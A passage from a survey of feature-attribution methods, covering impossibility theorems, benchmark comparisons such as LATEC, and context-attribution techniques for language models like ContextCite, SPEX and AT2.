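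On two benchmarks, the LPB scores from Seq2SHAP correlated with those from KernelSHAP at 0.989 and 0.991. These correlations are weaker evidence that the scores of individual tokens agree, because LPB averages over those scores and the training loss includes a term that rewards matching LPB. KernelSHAP with 200 samples reached 0.994 and 0.996, which also suggests that LPB is easy to estimate.

The speed made it practical to use LPB for a new purpose, correcting a model's answers. Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues took 374 questions that Qwen3-VL-8B had answered wrongly and, for each one, searched for an extra instruction that gave the lowest LPB. The search corrected 30.2% of the answers, compared with 1.9% for a fixed neutral instruction. The language model that proposed the instructions received only earlier instructions and their LPB scores, so the scores must have guided the search. However,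 the questions had only two possible answers, so any change to a wrong answer made it right. The same search might also turn some correct answers into wrong ones.

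## Theorems and large comparisons of attribution methods, from 2022

A learned explainer is no more informative than the scores it learned to reproduce. The tests of 2017 to 2022 found faults in particular attribution methods, usually on a few networks. Since then, researchers have proved theorems about whole families of methods and compared thousands of combinations of method, network and measure. The results often conflict, mostly because people want to draw different conclusions from the same scores.

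### Scores that cannot beat guessing

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that scores from SHAP, integrated gradients and similar methods do not in general justify conclusions about how a model's output changes when one feature moves away from its current value. A positive score for income in a loan model's explanation does not necessarily mean that earning a little more would help the customer, and a score of zero for a watermark on an X-ray does not necessarily mean that the model ignores it.

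They treat the reader of an explanation as someone who has to choose between two hypotheses using only the scores, for example "the output rises with income here" and "it falls". Specificity is the probability that the reader keeps the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability that the reader switches to the second when that one is true. Both are worst cases over all the models that fit the hypothesis. A reader who tosses a coin gets 0.5 for each. The theorem is that, whatever rule the reader uses,

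specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity,

which is no better than guessing.

The theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. Complete means that the scores add up to the difference between the output and the average output on the baseline. Linear here means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function. The theorem also requires the baseline to include values of the feature outside the range the reader is asking about, which a black image or a set of training data nearly always does. Finally, the class of possible models must be rich enough to combine the behaviour in question near the input with straight-line pieces further away, as ReLU networks of moderate size can.

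The proof constructs models that behave differently but have the same score. If a model depends on only one feature, linearity and completeness mean that the feature's score must equal the output at the input minus the average output on the baseline. The model's behavior elsewhere does not affect the score. The table shows three such models, with an input of 1 and a baseline of 0. Each model is linear between the listed points.

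| Model | Output at 0 | At 0.8 | At 1 | At 1.2 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.8 | 1 | 1.2 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 1.2 | 1 | 0.8 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 1.2 | 0 |

A and B have the same score, but increasing the feature raises A's output and lowers B's. A and C are identical between 0.8 and 1.2, but one has a score of 1 and the other has a score of 0. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that any local behaviour can occur with any score.

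For models like these, the plain gradient would be correct near the input. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that it always shows whether the output is sensitive to a feature if the change in that feature is small enough. Complete and linear methods do not improve as the change shrinks, because their scores still depend on a baseline that may be far from the input.

They give a medical example of the mistake. In 2021, Ruishan Liu and colleagues used Shapley values to study the eligibility rules of cancer trials, and took values near zero to mean that a rule had no effect on the trial's result. The theorem does not strictly cover this case, because it needs features with more than a few possible values, and a trial either applies a rule or doesn't. The conclusion is still unsafe, because a rule that helps in combination with some rules and hurts in combination with others can have an average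 effect of zero.

### How far the theorem applies to trained networks

A worst case over all possible networks may be a poor guide to the networks people actually train. Bilodeau and colleagues looked at more typical cases in two ways. In the first, they took a very simple family of models, such as ax² − x with a drawn from a standard normal distribution, and asked how often the score and the slope at x = 1 have opposite signs. If the baseline values average 0 and their squares average 0.75, the score is positive only when a is above 4, but the slope is positive whenever a is above 0.5, so the signs conflict in 31% of draws. They give a general range of 25 to 50%. But the figure depends heavily on the baseline. With a single baseline point at 0.87, the signs conflict in only about 1% of draws.

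They also trained ten networks on each of eight data sets, five with tabular data and three with small images. They moved one feature at a time up and down by 10% of its range, recorded whether the output was higher on the upper side and whether it varied unusually widely, and checked whether these results could be predicted from the scores. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tables, but every method was close to guessing on images. The image result is weaker evidence, because each feature was a single pixel while the SHAP scores came from masking whole groups of pixels.

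SHAP's scores are still correct as measurements. A positive score for income means that this income raised the output compared with the baseline, which is what a Shapley value measures. But people also read scores as advice about what to change, and the theorem rules out that reading unless they know more about the model.

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) counts an explanation as informative if the person who receives it learns something new about how the model behaves. Common local explanations fail this test if the person assumes little about the model in advance, and pass it if the person can assume that the model is robust or simple. The paper conjectures that only functions that are already simple have useful local explanations at every input. If so, that supports Rudin's case for interpretable models, because the networks people most want explained are the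 least likely to be that simple.

According to *Sum-of-Parts* (2023), a linear attribution can fail even on very simple functions with just one group of correlated features. The paper also proves a positive result for methods that score groups of features together, and contrasts this with Bilodeau and colleagues' work, which it says offers no clear way forward.

### Querying the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues do have a recommendation, which is to decide exactly what the question is and then run the model until it is answered. To find out whether the output depends on a feature within some range, for example, the user samples n values from that range, runs the model on each and looks for a change. If the model ignores the feature, the output never changes and there is never a false alarm. The probability of detecting a real dependence is, by their formula,

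1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ,

where ε is the smallest change in the output that matters, δ is the size of the range and L is the steepest slope the model can have. With ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and L = 1, five runs give a probability of 92%.

The number of runs needed rises exponentially with the number of features that change together. For ten features, such as ten pixels of a watermark, they estimate that a sensitivity above 90% takes roughly 20,000 runs. The user also has to know L, and for a deep network the provable limit may be far above the slopes that actually occur. The approach needs few runs for narrow questions. For example, Delaunay's test for whether two words act as an AND or an OR takes four.

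### One family of linear surrogates

Two methods can also disagree because they approximate the model in different places. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, showed that eight attribution methods all solve the same problem. Each one finds the linear model g that minimises the average of

loss(f, g)

over altered copies of the input x. The methods differ in how they alter x and in whether g has to match the target model's outputs or its gradients.

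| Method | Altered copies of the input | What g has to match |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | Masked at random, closer copies count more | Outputs |
| KernelSHAP | Masked at random, with Shapley weights | Outputs |
| Occlusion | Masks that single out one feature | Outputs |
| C-LIME | Gaussian noise added | Outputs |
| SmoothGrad | Gaussian noise added | Gradients |
| Plain gradient | Vanishingly small noise added | Gradients |
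| Integrated gradients | Scaled by a random factor from 0 to 1 | Gradients |
| Gradient times input | Scaled by a factor just below 1 | Gradients |

C-LIME is a version of LIME for continuous features. The scheme covers all the methods except Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation and DeepLIFT, so it blurs the distinction between explaining a network with a surrogate and explaining it without one. Calculating a gradient doesn't require fitting a second model, but the gradient is still the best linear surrogate for some neighbourhood and has the same limits as any other linear surrogate.

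Han and colleagues state the main limit as a "no free lunch" theorem. However well a linear explanation fits one neighbourhood, its largest error in some other neighbourhood is at least as large as the best linear model's largest error over all inputs. This is because the explanation is itself a linear model, so its largest error over all inputs can't be smaller than the best linear model's. Any neighbourhood containing the input where that error occurs satisfies the theorem. For the OR function, every linear formula is off by at least 0.25 on at least one of the four inputs. The Shapley scores are exact at (0, 0) and (1, 1) but give 0.5 at (1, 0), where the output is 1.

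This result is weaker than Bilodeau and colleagues' because the bad neighbourhood may be far from any input the user cares about, whereas their theorem concerns the neighbourhood of the input that the method explains.

Han and colleagues tested the idea on a World Health Organization table of life expectancy and on records of home equity loans. The explanations fell into two clusters, one from SmoothGrad and plain gradients and the other from LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, integrated gradients and gradient times input. The researchers then altered the features that each method ranked lowest, which should hardly change the output if the ranking is good. The methods in the larger cluster did best when those features were set to zero, while SmoothGrad and plain gradients did best when noise was added. The best method therefore depended on how the test altered the input. RISE benefited in the same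 way when Petsiuk and colleagues deleted pixels by setting them to zero.

It also accounts for what Satyapriya Krishna, Han and colleagues had called the disagreement problem. According to Han and colleagues' summary of that study, different methods often give conflicting explanations of the same prediction, and practitioners choose between them by personal preference and other rules of thumb.

Han and colleagues propose, as a better rule, that an explanation of a linear model should return the model's weights. For continuous features, plain gradients, SmoothGrad and C-LIME do this, while LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, integrated gradients and gradient times input return each weight multiplied by the feature's value. This is a reason to prefer gradients only if the reader wants to know how sensitive the output is to each feature. A reader may reasonably want the weight times the value instead,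 which is how much the feature adds to the output compared with a value of zero.

Their other argument against masking continuous features is stronger. A mask tests only two values of each feature, so it can miss everything in between. For example, sin(πx) is 0 at both x = 0 and x = 1, so masking gives x a score of zero at x = 1, although the slope there is −π.

### Exact Shapley values

Bad scores can also come from estimation error. Exact Shapley values take too many runs to compute for most networks, so almost everyone estimates them. In *Verified SHAP*, Boetius, Bassan and colleagues (2026) instead calculate guaranteed upper and lower bounds on the values. They use tools from neural network verification, which prove limits on a network's output over a whole range of inputs.

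To bound the Shapley value of feature i, their program VeriSHAP divides the possible sets of other features into branches. A branch fixes some features as present and some as absent and leaves the rest open. For each branch, the verification tool finds a lower and an upper limit on how much i adds to any set in it. If a branch fixes s features, r of them as present, its total Shapley weight is

1 / ( (s + 1) · C(s, r) ).

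The weighted sum of the lower limits is a lower bound on the Shapley value, and the upper limits give an upper bound in the same way. The program then splits the branches that contribute most to the gap between the bounds and repeats. For the AND function, x₁ adds between 0 and 1, so the first bounds are 0 and 1. After a split on x₂, x₁ adds exactly 0 in one branch and 1 in the other. Each branch has a weight of ½, so the Shapley value of x₁ is 0.5.

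Splitting helps when the network behaves almost linearly within large branches. VeriSHAP took 34 seconds to find the exact values for a convolutional network that classified handwritten digits, with each image divided into 64 squares. It could do this despite the 2⁶⁴ possible sets of squares because the output was constant over very many of them. On tables, VeriSHAP found exact values for up to 25 features, which took about five minutes. A standard program that tries every set was faster on the smaller tables but ran out of memory above 20 features.

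For a table with 60 features, VeriSHAP took 13 seconds to bound every value to within 10% of the network's output. But it failed to get useful bounds on three data sets with fewer features, so the number of features doesn't predict very well how hard the computation is.

With exact values, researchers can check the estimators on larger problems. LeverageSHAP, a recent estimator, was more accurate than KernelSHAP. Another, TreeMSR, did well on some tables and poorly on others.

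Boetius and colleagues write that they do not aim to defend SHAP's axiomatic foundations, and computing SHAP values exactly doesn't answer the main objections to them. The values still depend on the baseline, and AND and OR still get the same scores. Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem already applied to exact values, so an auditor who proves, rather than estimates, that a feature's value is zero still can't conclude that the model ignores the feature.

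### LATEC

Klein and colleagues built the largest of these comparisons, a benchmark called LATEC, which covers 17 methods and 20 measures. Eleven of the measures assess faithfulness, six assess robustness to small changes and three assess how simple the map is. The benchmark uses images, three-dimensional medical scans and point clouds, which are sets of points on the surface of an object. Three data sets and three network architectures for each type of input bring the total to 7,560 combinations.

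The table gives the average rank of some of the methods over the eleven faithfulness measures. Lower is better.

| Method | Images (17 methods) | Scans (17 methods) | Point clouds (14 methods) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT SHAP | 4.8 | 9.4 | 8.2 |
| Expected gradients | 5.9 | 7.0 | 8.0 |
| Gradient times input | 7.1 | 5.8 | 6.7 |
| Integrated gradients | 7.5 | 8.6 | 7.5 |
| DeepLIFT | 7.5 | 7.2 | 5.8 |
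| Grad-CAM | 8.0 | 12.8 | – |
| Plain gradient | 10.7 | 10.2 | 7.9 |
| KernelSHAP | 14.3 | 8.8 | 7.0 |
| LIME | 14.7 | 8.8 | 5.2 |

Expected gradients averages integrated gradients over many baselines drawn from the data, and DeepLIFT SHAP does the same for DeepLIFT. Klein and colleagues recommend expected gradients as a first choice and write that it is consistently among the best for faithfulness and robustness. Their results support this claim better for images and scans than for point clouds, where its faithfulness rank was only average. LIME came last on images and first on point clouds. This may be partly because LIME and KernelSHAP must first divide an image or scan into patches, and Klein and colleagues found the results very sensitive to the choice of patches.

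The rankings behind these averages differ widely between measures. On images, guided backpropagation ranked first by faithfulness correlation and last by ROAD. Faithfulness correlation measures how well the summed scores of masked pixels correlate with the change in the output. A method that traces relevance through a transformer's attention layers ranked first on three measures and sixteenth or seventeenth on three others.

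Klein and colleagues also tested whether the measures agreed on a method's rank more closely than random rankings would. For faithfulness on images, they did so in 44% of cases on average, with every case for expected gradients and none for occlusion. Whether occlusion looks good or bad in a study with one or two measures can therefore depend on which measures the study uses.

Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating feature attribution methods in the image domain*, also found that different measures seem to capture different properties. They found that results on one data set often don't carry over to another, and advise repeating the tests for each use. But Klein and colleagues found that rankings mostly did carry over between data sets of the same type. Gevaert and colleagues' eight data sets varied in input size, which may explain the difference.

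In both studies, a stronger theoretical basis didn't guarantee better results. Gevaert and colleagues report that the SHAP version of DeepLIFT, which takes more computation, doesn't always beat plain DeepLIFT. In LATEC, the SHAP version did better than plain DeepLIFT on images and worse on the other two types of input.

LATEC's ranking differs from Bilodeau and colleagues' findings but does not contradict them, because the two studies consider different changes to the input. Expected gradients is complete and linear, so Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem applies to it, and they found the plain gradient more reliable. On images, LATEC ranks expected gradients well above the plain gradient. Most of LATEC's faithfulness measures remove features or replace them with a baseline, which is a large change, while Bilodeau and colleagues asked about small changes near the input. Han and colleagues' experiment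 had already shown that the ranking reverses when the inputs are altered with noise instead of zeros. LATEC's tables are therefore the wrong basis for choosing a method to advise loan applicants, who need to know the effect of small changes.

A ranking also can't show whether the best method is good. Klein and colleagues say that LATEC compares methods but does not establish how faithful any one of them is. Establishing that requires networks whose mechanism the researchers know in advance. Benchmarks such as XAI-Units are based on this idea. Zhou and colleagues applied it by planting watermarks, and even the best method put much of its attribution in the wrong place.

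### Criteria that reverse each other's rankings

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness, three common criteria for faithfulness, can reverse each other's rankings even without randomness or human error. Infidelity is the average squared difference between the change in output that the scores predict and the actual change. Sufficiency is how far the output falls if only the top-ranked features remain, and comprehensiveness is how far it falls if those features are removed.

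Their example is a model with four features and an output of 20 when all are present. Removing feature 1 alone lowers the output by 12, and removing feature 2, 3 or 4 alone lowers it by 3, 2 or 1 respectively. The model also has strong joint effects. Features 1 and 2 by themselves give an output of only 1, while features 2 and 3 give 7. The table compares three explanations, and its last two criteria use the top two features of each.

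| Scores for features 1 to 4 | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each explanation is best by one criterion. The first exactly predicts the effect of removing any single feature, but its top two features are nearly useless without the others.

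The example proves that such reversals are possible, and LATEC is the better evidence that they are common. Shanklin and colleagues' larger claim is that reversals happen because the requirement that an explanation "accurately represents the model's behaviour" is incomplete. They rewrote eight criteria in one form with three parts: which altered inputs to compare with the original, what counts as a good response from the model, and how to combine the results. They argue that the requirement leaves all three open, because a list of features or scores can be read in more than one way. It might mean that the output needs these features, or that these features are enough to produce it. On this view, no single criterion is correct, and a developer has to justify one for a particular use.

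They apply this to credit decisions. Lenders in the United States must tell rejected applicants the principal reasons for the rejection, and researchers at Wells Fargo have proposed choosing the reasons with the largest Shapley values. Suppose a short credit history and high use of existing credit raise the log-odds of default by 4, but only in combination, while late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley value splits the joint effect equally, giving each factor 2, so a notice with two reasons names late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either reason in the notice. If the figure for credit use was wrong, the notice would not prompt the applicant to check it.

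Ranking the reasons by the effect of correcting each one alone would solve the problem in this case but create another when either of two faults is enough to trigger a penalty. Correcting only one of them would change nothing, so neither would appear in the notice. Shanklin and colleagues leave the choice open, but they think the baseline should be an applicant who only just qualified, since the notice has to explain why the rejected applicant did not.

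All eight criteria concern only the model's outputs. Someone who thinks faithfulness is about the network's internal calculation would reject them all, and Shanklin and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme doesn't cover that disagreement.

### Whether explanations help people predict a model

*Unifying VXAI* sorts 362 publications on measures that need no human participants into 41 groups, but it calls experiments with people the gold standard for whether an explanation helps anyone. In one such experiment, a simulation test, people see explanations and then try to predict the model's outputs on other inputs. Simulation tests don't ask people whether they like an explanation, which is a poor guide to its quality. *Unifying VXAI* cites the simulation tests of Hase and Bansal (2020) among the evidence that people struggle to judge how good explanations are. It also reports that people tend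 to trust a prediction more when it comes with an explanation, often without examining the explanation.

If a heatmap for "bird" highlights the sky, either the network relies on the sky or the method has failed, and a reader can't tell which from the map alone. A sensible-looking map can be just as misleading, since a faulty method can hide the network's faults.

LATEC's measures of simplicity conflict with human judgement. On images, all three rank LRP first and Grad-CAM in the bottom half, although Grad-CAM's maps look more compact and less noisy. Klein and colleagues attribute the conflict to the measures treating every pixel separately, which favours a few scattered dots over one clear region.

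Simulation tests agree better with the theorems. In Ribeiro and colleagues' study, students made more wrong predictions after seeing one LIME explanation than after seeing one anchor, and Han and colleagues' theorem gives a likely reason. A linear explanation fits only some neighbourhood, and LIME doesn't show where that neighbourhood ends.

Language models can now replace the students, as in Delaunay's experiment, which makes these tests much cheaper. Shapley scores alone did not help one of the models, Gemma4-31B, as expected, because the scores are the same for AND and OR. Adding the sign of the joint effect helped two of the four models a lot, but helped the other two little or not at all. A poor result in a simulation test may therefore be due to the reader's limitations rather than the explanation.

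## Surrogates for language model outputs, from 2024

The attribution methods described so far mostly explain a single number, such as a class score. A language model takes thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words) as input and generates text. To fit a surrogate like LIME's to such a model, researchers have to decide what counts as a feature, which number to explain and how many times they can run the model.

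The features are usually sentences or documents, since thousands of token scores would be hard to read and would take more runs to estimate. The number the surrogate predicts is usually the probability that the model would write the same response again. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, and the probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. A program can put the finished response after a shortened input and calculate this product from one forward pass, without generating new text.

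Such an explanation is about the exact wording of the response. If removing a sentence makes the model write "a 21-yard kick" instead of "21 yards", the probability of the original response falls even though the answer is the same. The program also needs token probabilities, so it doesn't work on a commercial model that returns only text.

### ContextCite

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) fitted a surrogate to find which parts of a supplied context led a language model to write a given statement. An ordinary citation instead points to text that supports the statement. If the model wrote the statement because it misread a sentence, ContextCite should point to that sentence, even though the sentence doesn't support the statement.

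The program splits the context into sentences and makes shortened copies, keeping each sentence with probability ½. It runs the model on each copy and records p, the probability of the original statement given that copy, the question and the response so far. It then converts p to log odds, log(p / (1 − p)), which can take any value. For a long statement p is tiny, so the log odds are almost the same as the log-probability. Finally, it fits a linear model by minimising

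Σ ( log odds − b − Σ wᵢvᵢ )² + λ Σ |wᵢ|,

where the first sum runs over the copies, vᵢ is 1 if the copy contains sentence i and 0 if not, and b is a constant. The penalty, known as LASSO, sets most of the weights to zero. The weights wᵢ are the attribution. Unlike LIME, ContextCite counts all copies equally, however much of the context they leave out.

In one example, Llama-3-70B wrote that Steven Wilson had worked with King Crimson and released the solo album "Grace for Drowning" in 2011. The surrogate gave the highest weights to the sentence with the album's release date (7.96) and the sentence that listed King Crimson among the artists Wilson had worked with (5.17). According to the surrogate, keeping the release-date sentence multiplies the odds of Llama-3-70B writing the statement by e^7.96, or about 2,900.

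ContextCite needs few runs because most statements depend on few sentences. The number of runs it needs grows in proportion to the number of sentences that matter, but only with the logarithm of the total number of sentences. For a response about the weather in Antarctica, 32 runs were enough for a context of 98 sentences, two of which accounted for most of the effect. A linear formula also suits log-probabilities better than plain probabilities. If each of two sentences makes a statement 100 times as likely, and both together make it 10,000 times as likely, their effects on the log-probability add up.

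Cohen-Wang and colleagues also used ContextCite to look for prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in a document. The injected text got the highest score more than 95% of the time, though one test set had only 20 handwritten attacks and another only 22 optimized ones. In one apparent failure, the model refused to summarize an article, and ContextCite attributed the refusal to a sentence about a protester who set himself on fire. The model refused even without the injected text, so ContextCite may well have been right.

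### Removing the top-ranked passages

The usual test of such scores is the top-k drop:

log p(response with the full context) − log p(response without the k highest-scoring passages).

Cohen-Wang and colleagues calculated it for k = 1, 3 and 5. With 32 runs, ContextCite matched or beat scores from attention weights, gradients, text similarity and leave-one-out, which removes one sentence at a time. Leave-one-out is the best possible method for k = 1 by definition, but it needs a run for every sentence, and the Wikipedia articles in one data set averaged 166 sentences. ContextCite also found more influential sentences than KernelSHAP, especially with few runs.

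The top-k drop can miss serious mistakes. Suppose the log-probability of a response is −1 if two passages are both present and −10 otherwise. Removing either passage, or both, lowers it by 9. A method that finds only one of them and adds an irrelevant passage therefore gets the same top-2 score as a method that finds both.

If the two passages instead contain the same fact, removing only one gives a drop of 0, as occlusion does for OR. For k = 1, a method that ranks either passage first therefore scores no better than one that picks an irrelevant passage. Random removal helps ContextCite handle duplicates, as it helps datamodels, but if m passages contain the fact, each one's weight in a linear fit is only 1/2^(m−1) of the full effect. With five passages, that is a sixteenth, and on average only one run in 32 removes all five.

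The drop also depends on what the model learned in training. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) explains that the test concerns contributions to the original response. If the model would give the same response without the context, even a perfect ranking produces almost no drop. A low score for a passage is then correct, but a user may take it to mean that the passage doesn't support the answer.

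A second test, the linear datamodeling score, removes random sets of passages and measures the rank correlation between the summed scores of the remaining passages and the actual probability of the response. This test covers more than the top few passages. ContextCite did well on it when the passages were sentences, but the correlation was lower for single words, perhaps because words depend on one another more than sentences do.

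Neither test detects an indirect influence. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example of a response that reads "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." The first sentence comes from the context, but the program keeps that sentence in place when explaining the second, so the context may appear to have no influence on the second. Removing part of the context can also change the meaning of the rest. In "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco", deleting the sentence about Charlie makes "he" refer to John.

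### SPEX

A linear surrogate has one weight per passage, so it has nowhere to record that two passages matter only together. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, give the example "Her acting never fails to impress", where linear methods treat "never" and "fails" as two separate positive words. Their surrogate adds terms for sets of features:

f(S) ≈ Σ F(T) · (−1)^|S ∩ T|.

S is the set of features that remain visible, and the sum runs over a small number of sets T. The coefficients F(T) form a Fourier transform of the masked outputs. The coefficients for the AND and OR functions are as follows.

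| Set T | AND | OR |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| x₁ | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| x₂ | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| x₁ and x₂ | 0.25 | −0.25 |

AND and OR have identical single-feature coefficients, but the pair's coefficient has a different sign for each. That coefficient is a quarter of the result of the four-run test that Delaunay used.

Finding the sets that matter is difficult because 100 features form about 79 million sets of up to five. SPEX arranges its masks so that the coefficients fall into 256 groups and it can measure the sum of each group. Few coefficients are large, so many groups contain only one large coefficient. To identify the features in that coefficient's set, SPEX repeats the measurements with some features flipped between visible and masked. Flipping feature 7 reverses the sign of only those coefficients whose sets include feature 7. SPEX flips combinations of features chosen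 by an error-correcting code, the kind used to recover messages from a noisy channel, so the number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the number of features. Testing one feature at a time would take 100 rounds.

SPEX predicted the outputs for randomly masked inputs up to 20% better than linear methods. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles, it also found more of the sentences that people had marked as necessary for the answer. The HotpotQA result is evidence that the explanations are plausible, but the model may have used other sentences.

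Kang and colleagues also applied SPEX to GPT-4o mini, using a puzzle in which a runaway trolley is heading away from five people. The model got it wrong 92.1% of the time. They found that the two occurrences of "trolley", combined with "pulling" and "lever", pushed the model towards the wrong answer, which suggests that it was answering the familiar version of the puzzle.

### ProxySPEX

SPEX needs about 20,000 model runs for 100 features. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) needs about a tenth as many. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues noticed that when a large set of features has a strong joint effect, its smaller subsets usually do too. Boosted trees learn such patterns well. ProxySPEX masks features at random, fits boosted trees to the model's outputs and calculates the trees' Fourier coefficients exactly. About 200 coefficients were enough to preserve the fit's accuracy.

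The trees are a surrogate for the language model, and the short list of coefficients is a surrogate for the trees. ProxySPEX searches for the set of features whose removal should change the output most, instead of ranking features one by one. Removing the sets it chose changed the output over 20% more than removing those chosen by a sparse linear surrogate. With the same number of runs, SPEX did worse than the linear surrogate on three of the four data sets.

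ProxySPEX works well on AND functions because each feature in an AND also has its own coefficient. XOR, which is high only when exactly one of two passages is present, has no single-feature coefficients, so a tree's first split on either passage doesn't improve its fit, and the tree may never make the second. Butler and colleagues confirmed in simulations that the trees do badly on functions without the nested pattern. They also applied ProxySPEX to training examples, where it separated redundant photographs from those that help only in combination, which ordinary datamodels can't do.

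### OddSHAP

Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, use the same trees for the opposite purpose, to estimate single-feature scores more accurately. Any function of the visible set S is the sum of two parts:

odd part = ( f(S) − f(Sᶜ) ) / 2 and even part = ( f(S) + f(Sᶜ) ) / 2,

where Sᶜ contains the features that are not in S. The Shapley values depend only on the odd part. To see why, take any order in which the features arrive and then reverse it. If f is even, what a feature adds in one order is exactly what it takes away in the other, so its average is zero.

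This also explains why AND and OR have the same Shapley values. In both functions, the odd part is ½ when both inputs are present, −½ when neither is, and 0 when only one is. The two functions differ only in the even part, which the Shapley value discards.

The method, OddSHAP, runs the model on random sets of features and their complements, then subtracts the paired outputs to remove the even part. It uses ProxySPEX to find the strongest interactions among odd numbers of features, then fits a regression to those and to the single features. At about 100 runs per feature, OddSHAP had the best average rank of eleven estimators on eight problems. It came second on the only language problem, movie reviews of 14 tokens. At 100 runs per feature, an average HotpotQA context of 42 sentences would take about 4,200 runs. Fumagalli and colleagues measured only the error against exact Shapley values,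 not the effect of removing the top features.

### Relevance propagation through attention

Layer-wise relevance propagation needs only one forward and one backward pass. Its standard rules don't fit transformers, however, because attention layers multiply two sets of activations together and use the softmax function to turn comparison scores into weights that add up to 1. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), early versions for transformers left out the blocks between the attention layers.

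Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, derived new rules for both operations. For a softmax with inputs xᵢ, outputs sᵢ and relevance Rᵢ arriving at each output, input i receives

xᵢ · ( Rᵢ − sᵢ · Σ Rⱼ ).

For inputs 2 and 0, a softmax outputs about 0.88 and 0.12. If the first output has a relevance of 1 and the second has none, the first input receives 0.24 and the second 0. The remaining 0.76 goes to a constant term, because a softmax gives non-zero outputs even when all its inputs are zero. For a product of two activations, AttnLRP splits the relevance equally, as the Shapley value does. Achtibat and colleagues report that AttnLRP was more faithful than the other methods they tested, including methods that mask the input.

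The equal split makes the scores depend on how a network arranges its calculation. If it computes abc as (ab)c, c gets half the relevance and a and b get a quarter each, but if it computes a(bc), a gets half. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) reports this kind of inconsistency in AttnLRP, and finds that skipping the softmax brings the scores closer to leave-one-out scores. *Revisiting LRP* adds that these methods ignore the part of a transformer that encodes each token's position, so some relevance disappears.

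### Learned weights for attention heads

Attention weights cost nothing extra, because the model computes them anyway, but they are unreliable as explanations. Averaging them over all attention heads, the units that each compute their own set of weights, gives good attributions for some models and poor ones for others. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, trained a method called AT2 to use some heads more than others. The score of a passage is

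Σ θₕ · (attention from the response to the passage in head h),

with one learned number θₕ for each head. AT2 learns these numbers by predicting how random removals change the probability of the response. Training uses 2,000 examples with 32 removals each, or 64,000 runs, after which an explanation takes less than half the time of one forward pass. Compared with ContextCite at 32 runs, AT2 saves computation after about 2,000 explanations.

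AT2 is a learned explainer like FastSHAP's network, but far simpler. It did about as well as separate linear surrogates fitted with many runs per response, even on Phi-3.5-mini, where average attention did badly. Training it on a general collection of instructions worked about as well as training it on the task itself. Both the training and the tests rely on removal, so the results show that AT2 predicts the effects of removal, but not that the heads with large θₕ carried the information.

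*AttriBoT* (2024) describes another way to save runs: use a smaller language model to pick out the promising passages, then use the target model only on those. This is risky if the two models use the context differently. Chlenski and colleagues found that the effects of deleting a sentence often differ between models, even when their answers agree.

| Method | Language models | Tasks | Runs per explanation | Removal of top-ranked parts |
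|---|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | Llama-3-8B, Phi-3-mini | News summaries, questions about articles | 32 to 256 | Matched or beat four simpler methods |
| SPEX | Llama-3.2-3B | HotpotQA, DROP (arithmetic and counting from a text) | About 20,000 for 100 features | Beat linear methods on long inputs |
| ProxySPEX | Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3-8B | HotpotQA, DROP | About 3,100 to 7,200 for 64 to 128 sentences | Over 20% more change than a linear surrogate |
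| OddSHAP | DistilBERT | Short movie reviews | 1,440 for 14 tokens | Not measured |
| AttnLRP | Llama 2, Mixtral 8x7B, Flan-T5 | Text prediction and question answering | 1 forward, 1 backward | Better than the alternatives tested |
| AT2 | Llama-3.1-8B, Phi-3.5-mini | News summaries, three sets of questions | Under 1, after 64,000 in training | Similar to a linear surrogate with many runs |

### Reasoning models

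A reasoning model generates a long chain of thought before its answer, and that text becomes part of the input for the answer. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry also used AT2 to attribute the answers of DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B to its earlier thoughts, and the results were again similar to those of separate surrogates.

Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, scored the influence of every reasoning step on every later step. Their method, AttriCoT, deletes one sentence of the question or one reasoning step at a time and records the average log-probability of the tokens in each later step. It then fits a separate linear model for each later step. The method needs only one run per deletion to compute all the scores.

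AttriCoT was tested on four open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, using five sets of problems in mathematics, science, general knowledge and logic. The test removed reasoning steps and measured the area under the resulting curve. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, AttriCoT improved on Thought Anchors, an earlier masking method, by up to 15 to 30% depending on the model. It improved on asking a language model to rate the steps by up to 70 to 165%.

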